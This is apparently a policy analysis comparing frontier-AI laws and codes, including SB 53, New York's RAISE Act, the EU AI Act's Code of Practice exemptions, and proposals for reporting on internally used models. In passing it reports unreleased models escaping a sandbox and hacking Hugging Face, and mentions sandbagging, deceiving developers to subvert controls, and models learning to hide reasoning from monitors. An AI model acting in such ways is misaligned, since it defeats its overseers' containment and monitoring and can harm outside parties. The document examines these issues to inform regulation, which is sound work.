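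The original Act could also cover a smaller model distilled from a larger one if the two had similar capabilities and the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. Coverage therefore depended partly on comparing capabilities, as it had in the early draft of California's SB 1047. The amended Act has no such provision, so it covers a distilled model only if that model's own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

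A legislator introduced the amendment to New York's RAISE Act in January 2026, and the governor signed it in March. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's alignment with California an example of the "Sacramento Effect." The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original Act had allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. As in California, the penalties for reporting failures apply only to large developers.

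California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but the gap can be wider because the periods can start at different times. If engineers find strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 11 March, the New York report is due on 4 March, provided the first signs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 11 March, which would make the report due on 26 March. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a developer with customers across the country will usually have to meet the earlier deadline.

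New York can also add reporting duties without new legislation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and may consider requiring more information, including details after an incident, if it decides this would improve safety and transparency. California gave no agency a comparable power. Large developers in New York must also register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay a share of its costs.

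Illinois adds the outside audit that California dropped from SB 53. Under the engrossed text, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and give it access to the unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe. A company with high capability thresholds could therefore pass the audit as easily as one with low thresholds.

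None of the three laws exempts a model for being no riskier than one already released. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, has a provision that appears to compare a model's capabilities or risks of critical harm with those of a frontier model the developer has already evaluated, but the bill is not part of the Act that the governor signed.

### Proposals to change who is covered

Which companies SB 53 should cover was still an open question a year after it passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The report treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. On this view, the most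 important developers to cover are those with information the government lacks, and compute and revenue are only rough guides to which developers those are.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That argument supports letting developers write their own frameworks, but it is harder to reconcile with a fixed compute threshold, which is itself a prescriptive rule and can become outdated.

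In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed. The request was prompted by an incident in late July, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents.

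SB 53 requires incident reports on frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, so the incident was not exempt simply because the models were unreleased. The state's reporting system must also record whether an incident involved internal use. The incident more likely fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and stealing another company's data would not normally qualify. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

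OpenAI proposed extending the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal could change the law's scope for models in training. A developer that has completed 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, because it has begun training a frontier model. But on a literal reading, the unfinished model is not yet a frontier model, so the developer has no duty to report an incident involving it.

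For a finished model that the developer is still evaluating, the new incident definition would matter more than the change in scope. OpenAI's definition closely fits the July hack but is otherwise narrow. For example, it would not cover a model that damaged only its developer's own systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security controls.

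Newsom's administration has since proposed going much further. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, wider incident reporting, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the standards did apply to all AI companies, some duties would no longer depend on the 10^26 threshold. The Legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. The state's existing laws on outside checks are much weaker. According to Moses, SB 813 creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

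## The EU's two steps: a compute presumption, then a comparison

The EU also starts with training compute, but uses it as a proxy for how a model compares with the most advanced ones. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), which Samwald and colleagues reproduce in the Code of Practice, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Applying that definition to every new model would be slow, so Article 51 presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

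Developers that have signed the Code can then compare the new model with one particular earlier model. If the new model is no riskier, they may skip some of the Code's duties.

### The definition behind the threshold

The definition in Article 3(64) becomes harder to meet each time a developer releases a better model. A model that met it in 2024 could be far behind by late 2026 without having changed. The threshold, however, stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission amends it. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 50 times that amount, so a new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations is above the threshold but may be well behind the frontier.

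The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". It adds that some less advanced models may also pose such risks because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the compute threshold was becoming a less accurate guide to which models meet the definition. They explained in a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, using measures of capability, and giving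 developers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption.

The mismatch burdens small developers more in the EU than it would in California, because the AI Act has no revenue test. A start-up with no sales that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53. In the EU, its model is presumed to pose systemic risk. If the start-up signs the Code, it may give less detail in its Model Report but must still write one.

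Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act turns systemic risk into "a flexible yet uncertain legal category". The compute presumption removes much of that uncertainty for developers who train models with far more or far less than 10^25 operations, but it removes less for those near the threshold or those well above it whose models are mediocre.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

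The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure, including the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. A signatory of the Code must also finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release. A signatory that notifies on 1 March and plans to release on 5 April must finalise its framework by 22 March, two weeks before release.

The duty to notify depends on a model's capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that the model has them. A developer that matched the best models using 6 × 10^24 operations would also have to notify. But it would have to conclude that its own model qualified without the compute presumption, and that conclusion would bring several burdensome duties.

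A developer whose model is above the threshold may submit arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission expects these arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Test results showing that the model is well behind the current leading models would be relevant, but the developer's small size probably would not.

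The Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficient, and the model then counts as one with systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, which helps explain why the chairs wanted a faster route.

This procedure serves the same purpose as the limited duty exemption once proposed in California's SB 1047, but the regulator decides instead of the developer. It has a similar timing problem, because a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows in advance that the model will cross the threshold. Its notification, and any arguments sent with it, may therefore be due before there is a model to test. The developer could extrapolate from smaller models, but the Commission might reasonably find that unconvincing. Article 52 does not mention a later opportunity to submit arguments.

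### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its training compute is below 10^25 operations. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, performance on benchmarks and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

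A cheap, popular model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have the same duties as a frontier model. Under SB 53, by contrast, neither the number of users nor test scores can bring a model within the law's scope.

Under Article 52, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. The article gives no such right to a developer whose arguments against the compute presumption have failed, even though its model may fall further behind the frontier every month.

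The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would help outsiders tell which models are above 10^25 operations.

### Changing the threshold and enforcing the Act

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation it makes under powers delegated by the EU's legislators. Parliament or the member states can block such an act, but the change doesn't require a new law, whereas California's Legislature would have to pass one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks.

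According to the European Commission's official text, the Commission had not used this power by late July 2026. The Digital Omnibus left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged and mainly delayed other parts of the Act. For example, the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those for general-purpose models, will now apply from December 2027 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

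The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, which cover evaluation, risk mitigation, incidents and cybersecurity. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes the remark and describes it as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

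The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone. Staffing matters especially for the Code's comparisons, because the developer makes them and the Office is often the only outsider that can check them.

### Who has signed the Code

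The Code is a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's compulsory duties. Under Article 55(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, developers may rely on an approved code until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

The European Commission (2025) says that signing the Code reduces developers' administrative burden and gives them more legal certainty. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

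Model Safeguards' *Executive Summary*, an online overview of AI rules, lists 28 signatories to the Code. Besides the large developers, they include IBM, ServiceNow, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. None of the listed signatories is Chinese, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties. The safety chapter is relevant only to signatories with a model that is above the threshold or that the Commission has designated, so probably far fewer than 28 companies can use its exemptions.

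A non-signatory such as Meta cannot simply invoke those exemptions, but it could propose a similar comparison as part of its own method of compliance. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission draws on the Code when assessing non-signatories' approaches, so it would at least be familiar with the argument.

### Which models can serve as the baseline

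Appendix 2 of the Code governs the comparison. The baseline is a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions.

Under the first condition, the model must normally have been through the Code's full risk assessment, its developer must have judged the risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 meets this condition without any of these steps.

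OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were all available by then. If OpenAI released a small model in late 2026 that was no more capable than o3, the company could use o3 as the baseline even if the AI Office had never received a Model Report on o3. The concession was hard to avoid because no model had completed the Code's process when the Code was published. It becomes less useful for leading models as they improve, since a model that clearly surpasses everything from mid-2025 will not pass the comparison, but it could remain useful for smaller, cheaper models for years.

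Under the second condition, the signatory must have enough visibility into the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. A signatory is assumed to have this visibility into its own models, and into another company's model if it has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.

This favours established developers. Anthropic can compare a new Claude with an old one, but it could not normally use Gemini as the baseline, because Google does not share Gemini's parameters. A new company has no earlier models. It could download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but it may still lack details of how the developer trained it. Unless it gets those details or shows sufficient visibility in some other way, it will have to put its first model through the full process, even if that model is clearly weaker than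 a dozen others on the market.

The rule makes sense because two models with the same test scores can differ in how easily users get around their safeguards, and an outsider might not discover this. But under the rule, the reporting burden depends partly on who built the model.

The third condition is that there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. For a model from before July 2025, this is the only condition that directly concerns its safety. It is a weak check on a barely tested model, because a developer that has not looked for problems may have few grounds for concern.

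### When a new model is similarly safe or safer

Once a signatory has a reference model, it must show that the new model meets three more conditions for each systemic risk it has identified, taking each risk separately. Four risks are compulsory for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

1. **Scenarios.** The signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. It has to go through the Code's usual process for identifying risks before it can reach this conclusion.
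2. **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. **Known differences.** The signatory knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

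If a new model scores slightly below the reference model on virology questions, it may qualify for biological risk. If it also solves 48% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 40% for the reference model, it almost certainly fails for cyber offence. If it instead matches the reference model on both tests but can operate a computer without supervision, which the reference model cannot, it meets the benchmark condition, but the first and third conditions may still rule it out.

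The third condition covers only known differences. A thorough developer will know of more differences than a careless one, so it may find the exemption harder to claim.

The comparison is between single versions of each model, which matters because companies often offer the same underlying model with different tools or safeguards. A chatbot version may qualify while an agent version with access to a user's files does not. GovAI notes that biological risk evaluations have mostly covered standard public versions. They have less consistently covered settings such as trusted access programmes, in which selected users may get a model with looser restrictions. A signatory could not use the standard version's result to exempt a version with looser restrictions.

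#### How large the margin has to be

The signatory must allow "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in the benchmarks, the known differences and its visibility into the reference model. The Code gives no figure, and simple sampling error is enough to show that the size of the margin matters a lot.

Suppose both models answer 60% of a 200-question test correctly. If the questions are a random sample of everything the test is meant to measure, the standard error of each score is:

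√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points (3.5 × √2), so the new model could be several points better even if the scores are equal. To be 95% confident that the new model is no better, the developer would need it to score about 8 points lower (1.645 × 4.9). With 2,000 questions, a score about 2.5 points lower would be enough. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the error further.

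If the safety margin requires this kind of confidence, it would exclude many models whose scores equal the baseline's. But the benchmark condition expressly accepts equal scores, and even slightly higher ones if the difference is negligible. A signatory can probably satisfy both provisions by using large tests, or by relying on further evidence when scores are close. The Code initially leaves that judgement to the signatory.

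The signatory must run even these "light-weight" tests under the Code's general rules for evaluations, which require methods that bring out a model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The evaluation organisation METR lists possible tests in its template *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), but cautions that benchmark scores do not map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm.

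#### If the baseline loses its status

A reference model can lose its status if it turns out to be less safe than its developer believed. The signatory then has six months to find another suitable baseline for the newer model or to complete every step it had skipped. For example, if researchers discovered on 1 March that users could easily disable the reference model's safeguards, and the model lost its status that day, the signatory could have until 1 September to complete the skipped steps for the newer model.

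The exemption might therefore continue for months after the reason for it no longer applies. But if the discovery materially undermined the reasons for judging the newer model's risks acceptable, the signatory would still have to reassess that model and update its report within a reasonable time.

### What a signatory may skip

The Code attaches five exemptions to this status:

| Provision | What the signatory may skip | When |
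|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.5 | Evaluation by independent outside experts as part of the full risk assessment | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Measure 3.5 | Free access for independent evaluators after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Measure 7.6 | Model Report updates every six months, otherwise due for its most capable models | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
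| Measure 10.2 | Publication of a summary of the Model Report | If the model qualifies |
| Measure 10.2 | Publication of a summary of the safety framework | If all of the signatory's models qualify |

The most valuable exemption before release is probably the one from outside evaluation. An evaluation takes staff, computing power and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of them. A signatory can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then treat their absence as a further source of uncertainty about the risks.

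The exemption from six-monthly updates also spares the signatory the new full risk assessment that each regular update requires. But it matters only for the few models that are among the signatory's most capable and yet no riskier than an earlier one. Even for those, the signatory is already excused from the update if the model has not changed or a more capable one is less than a month from release.

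Measure 10.2 does not specify whether a model must qualify on every risk or only on some to be exempt from publication. The sensible reading is every risk, since a developer could otherwise skip the summary for a model that was safer with biology but more dangerous with hacking. Even when the exemption does not apply, the Code requires publication only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. SB 53 has no such condition, so a large developer that skips the EU summary would still have to publish its risk summaries in California if the model was above 10^26 operations.

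### What a signatory must still do

The main remaining duty is to produce a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must include the usual contents and explain how the reference model and the new model meet each condition in Appendix 2. If no outside evaluator took part, the signatory must also justify that under Measure 7.4.

Any signatory may shorten much of this by referring to information it has already given the AI Office. It may also write one report for several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. For a family of models released together, these two rules might save as much writing as the exemption.

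A signatory does not need approval before it uses the exemption. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the day of release, but it may accept the full report up to 15 business days later if the signatory acts in good faith and sends an interim report. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable but does not have to include the Measure 7.3 justification, so the Office might not see the detailed case for the exemption until three weeks after release.

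The signatory must also keep monitoring the model, maintain its safeguards and update the report if something undermines its conclusions, such as further training or access to new tools. Its incident-reporting duties continue in full, and the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing appears to fit that category, although it is less clear how far the Code covers unreleased models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

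The main loss is scrutiny by people other than the regulator. The AI Office still receives a report, but independent evaluators may lose their access and the public may lose the summary. That is reasonable if the comparison is sound, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a flawed one.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The criticism applies well to words such as "material" and "negligible" in Appendix 2. It is less fair to the rest of the Code, which requires signatories to justify the exemption in writing, keep track of key decisions and provide them on request. The Office can ask why a developer considered a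 two-point increase negligible, but it has no published figure to compare the answer with.

### The separate exemption for security

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. The commitment has its own exemption, which uses a different baseline. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

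The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The open-weight model therefore only has to be more capable. It doesn't have to be safe, and the signatory doesn't need to have built it or to know how its developer trained it. Even a dangerous open-weight model, which could never be a safe reference model under Appendix 2, can exempt every weaker model from Commitment 6.

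The result can change without any action by the signatory. Suppose a company has an unreleased model, and a competitor publishes the parameters of a stronger one. From that day, the Code no longer requires the company to protect the weaker model with its detailed security measures, such as encrypting stored parameters and checking the backgrounds of staff with access to them. The company would still need to protect the model, because the AI Act separately requires an adequate level of cybersecurity.

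Commitment 6 also refers to capabilities in general, while Appendix 2 compares models one risk at a time. The Code does not explain how to rank a model that is worse than an open-weight rival at most tasks but better at designing proteins. It does ask signatories to interpret every provision in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so the cautious answer is that the company should keep protecting a model with any dangerous capability that the open-weight one lacks.

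Even the basic rule is easy to misstate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) calls for robust security for models "whose capabilities are not inferior to those of at least one" downloadable model. The Code exempts a model that is weaker than at least one open-weight model, even if it is stronger than another. A reader could take METR's sentence to mean that such a model needs protection because it is stronger than one of them.

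### From "safely derived" to "similarly safe"

The comparison in Appendix 2 developed from the earlier concept of "safely derived models", a term used in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). METR based its older *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* mainly on the third draft and used the same term as a section heading.

"Derived" suggests that the new model comes from the safe one, for example through fine-tuning or distillation. The final conditions do not require this, and the change of name reflects that. A developer that trains a model from scratch, with a new design and new data, can still compare it with an older model if the developer can show that none of the differences materially raises the risk.

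Dropping the descent requirement makes the exemption available to more models but removes a useful piece of evidence. A developer that makes a smaller copy of a model it has studied closely has some reason to expect familiar behaviour, whereas it has to rely more on tests for a model trained from scratch. The FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice* describes the final clause as "pretty broad ranging" and as one of the provisions that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

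METR's later templates show how a company might write the final rule into its framework. They draw mainly on the Code and include placeholders for companies to fill in. The August 2025 template provides for outside evaluations unless the model is similarly safe or safer, or the company finds no qualified evaluators. The November version has a section on similarly safe or safer models and exempts them from the six-monthly reassessment and from the duty to give outside evaluators access after release.

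The templates are guides to compliance, not endorsements. In the November version, METR says it does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels or represents what METR would recommend without regulation.

The public cannot see how often signatories use the exemption. Signatories send the justification for each claim to the AI Office under confidentiality rules, and a successful claim removes the duty to publish the summary in which outsiders might have read about it. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work aligns with the Code, but a general account like this need not identify the models that a company has treated as similarly safe.

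## Relative-risk tests for models used inside the developer

The EU Code's comparison matters most when a signatory is about to release a model, but by then its staff may have been using the model for months. They use it to write code, run experiments and help train its successors, often giving it access to systems that customers can't reach. A model can also harm outsiders before its release, as when unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

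Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's documents to trace the timeline of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic used an early version internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. It then gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because it expected general availability to speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it.

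Models used in-house may also lack the safeguards added for the public. Developers make "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, partly because refusals make it harder to measure what a model can do. An employee with access to one has a more dangerous tool than any customer has. Anthropic made helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview during training and used one in a trial measuring how much the model helped people write virology protocols.

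Rules tied to release don't cover this period well. An extreme case is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the bill prohibits deploying non-compliant systems but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a non-compliant model in-house for years without violating the prohibition. SB 53 covers this period better because it also requires large developers to report to the state on internal use.

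The gap could widen if, as Delaney and colleagues expect, companies become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would also help their competitors.

### A three-question test for internal models

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a relative-risk test to decide when a developer should report on a model it uses in-house. The developer asks three questions in order.

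**Does the system pose more risk than any the developer has released?** It could do so for any of these reasons:

- It is more capable, for example because it belongs to the next generation or has had further training that makes it much better at working independently.
- It has fewer safety and oversight features, as a helpful-only version does.
- The developer trained it in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. One example is a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of human language, so that nobody can read its reasoning.

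If the answer is no, the developer owes nothing beyond whatever the law requires.

**When to update a safety case.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a system is acceptably safe. It covers whether the model could cause serious harm without detection (means), whether it is inclined to (motive), and whether access controls and monitoring would stop it (opportunity). It also covers employees who might misuse or steal the model. If the risk from any of these factors has risen since the last report, the developer should send the regulator an update within 14 days. The update should be comprehensive if the change significantly undermines the safety case. Otherwise, it need only cover what changed. A serious unforeseen incident should also prompt a new safety case.

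Once three months have passed since its last report, the developer sends another. If little has changed, the new report can largely repeat the previous one.

Mythos Preview's capabilities alone would have put it in scope. If the 14 days had run from the start of internal use, the regulator would have received a new safety case by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. By comparison, a company that sends California its summaries every three months and sent one on 23 February would not have to send the next until 23 May.

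A comparison with released models can miss a problem that those models share. Delaney and colleagues describe at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. Such training can teach a model to hide suspicious reasoning. The incidents affected Mythos Preview and two models Anthropic had released, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. On this point alone, Mythos Preview might not have counted as riskier than the released models.

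The first question would also be clearer if it listed access as a separate reason for bringing a system into scope. Suppose a company lets a model it has already released edit the code that trains its next model. The model is no more capable than before and may have the same filters, but it now has an opportunity to do harm that no customer's copy has. The general rule would seem to cover this system, and the guide's definition of internal use includes released models with expanded access. But none of the listed reasons clearly describes it, and under the guide a single new tool does not by itself bring a system into scope.

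The guide uses a different baseline once a system is in scope. The safety case should then show that internal use adds no meaningful risk relative to publicly available AI systems and other tools, including those of other companies. A developer that trails its rivals might therefore have to report on a new model but easily justify using it internally.

### How the test fits the law

The three-question test is a recommendation that companies aren't legally required to follow. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code sets a 14-day deadline for updating a safety case on internal use, and SB 53 doesn't require a safety case.

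Because SB 53 covers models by compute, Delaney and colleagues advise developers to send at least a brief report on any model above 10^26 operations, even if it is no riskier than their public models. Their test also covers some models that SB 53 omits. If a company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and found it riskier than any model the company had released, they would advise a report even though SB 53 would not require one.

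In the EU, they see a partial match with the Code of Practice's exemption for similarly safe or safer models. A model used in-house may qualify for lighter reporting if it is no riskier than a public model the developer has already assessed. The match is only partial because the Code sets its own conditions for the baseline and still requires a Model Report from a developer that uses the exemption.

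The guide describes the duty to publish a framework on internal-use risks as applying to each frontier developer, but SB 53 imposes it only on large ones. The guide's recommendations could become binding on these large developers indirectly. If one wrote the 14-day deadline into its published framework and then missed it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

### Whether the EU rules reach unreleased models

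It is uncertain whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply before a developer releases a model, a question Kwon and Casper examine. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. For AI systems, it also covers "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. The Act does not extend "putting into service" to models.

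Recital 97 may close the gap, because it treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that engineers use in-house usually comes with tools, permissions and connections to company infrastructure, which together make it a system. On this reading, a company that puts such a system into service in the EU has placed the model on the market, even if no customer uses it.

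Other provisions support the opposite reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, although under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. In addition, recitals only help interpret a law and do not create duties on their own.

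Kwon and Casper read the Act's research exemptions narrowly. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system is placed on the market or put into service, which they take to cover only work done before any deployment, including internal deployment. Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and they argue that using a model to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify. Their reading is reasonable, but they acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

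The practical effect depends on when the Model Report is due. Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires this report when a developer places a model on the market, so for a model used only internally, the AI Office mainly receives the developer's general safety framework and any incident reports. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, it should also make the Model Report due.

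For Mythos Preview, the two readings could put the due dates six weeks apart. If internal use counts, and Anthropic used the model in the EU, a report would have been due around 24 February. If internal use does not count, no report would have been due before Anthropic gave the model to its partners in April, and then only if this placed the model on the EU market.

The Code gives some support to the broader reading. Delaney and colleagues, who also find the EU's coverage less clear-cut than California's, note that the Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory. It also asks signatories to describe in the Model Report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If the developer eventually releases the model, the AI Office could at least learn from the report how the developer had used it internally.

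### What a report on internal use should contain

Under both California's law and the EU Code, developers have a lot of discretion over what they report about internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest what to include. They group possible disclosures under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and would give priority to four:

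- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the capabilities of models used in-house differ from those of public models in relevant fields;
- which safety measures apply to models used in-house;
- what share of changes to the training process for frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

The researchers compiled the list by reviewing research on internal deployment and automated AI research, looking at what companies already publish, and choosing the information they judged would help most with the risks described in that research. They did not test whether the information would help regulators make better decisions, or calculate what it would cost developers to provide.

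Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the work a model does, so they cover any model that carries out "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it. This definition clearly includes the released model that edits training code, which the three-question test handles less well. But a company whose engineers all use its public model for this work would have to report on that model even if its risks had hardly changed.

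They recommend that developers report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They cite the safety-case test as one way to define a significant change, but also want developers to report new privileged uses that the existing safety case already covers. Otherwise, a regulator might not learn that a company had started using a model to generate training data if the company had already concluded that this was safe.

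### The triggers that developers set for themselves

Some companies have adopted relative-risk tests for their own reporting. The most detailed is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal model whose potential risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

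Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. OpenAI's test is looser. According to Charnock and colleagues, its Preparedness Framework covers agents used inside the company if they substantially advance the limits of AI capability.

| | Status | What prompts a report between regular ones | Deadline | Regular reports |
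|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Delaney and colleagues | Recommendation | A system riskier than any the developer has released, if the last safety case no longer holds | 14 days | Every three months |
| Charnock and colleagues | Recommendation | A significant change in internal use | Not specified | Every 90 days |
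| Anthropic | Company policy | Risks significantly above those of any model it has publicly analysed | 30 days after Anthropic determines this | Every three to six months |

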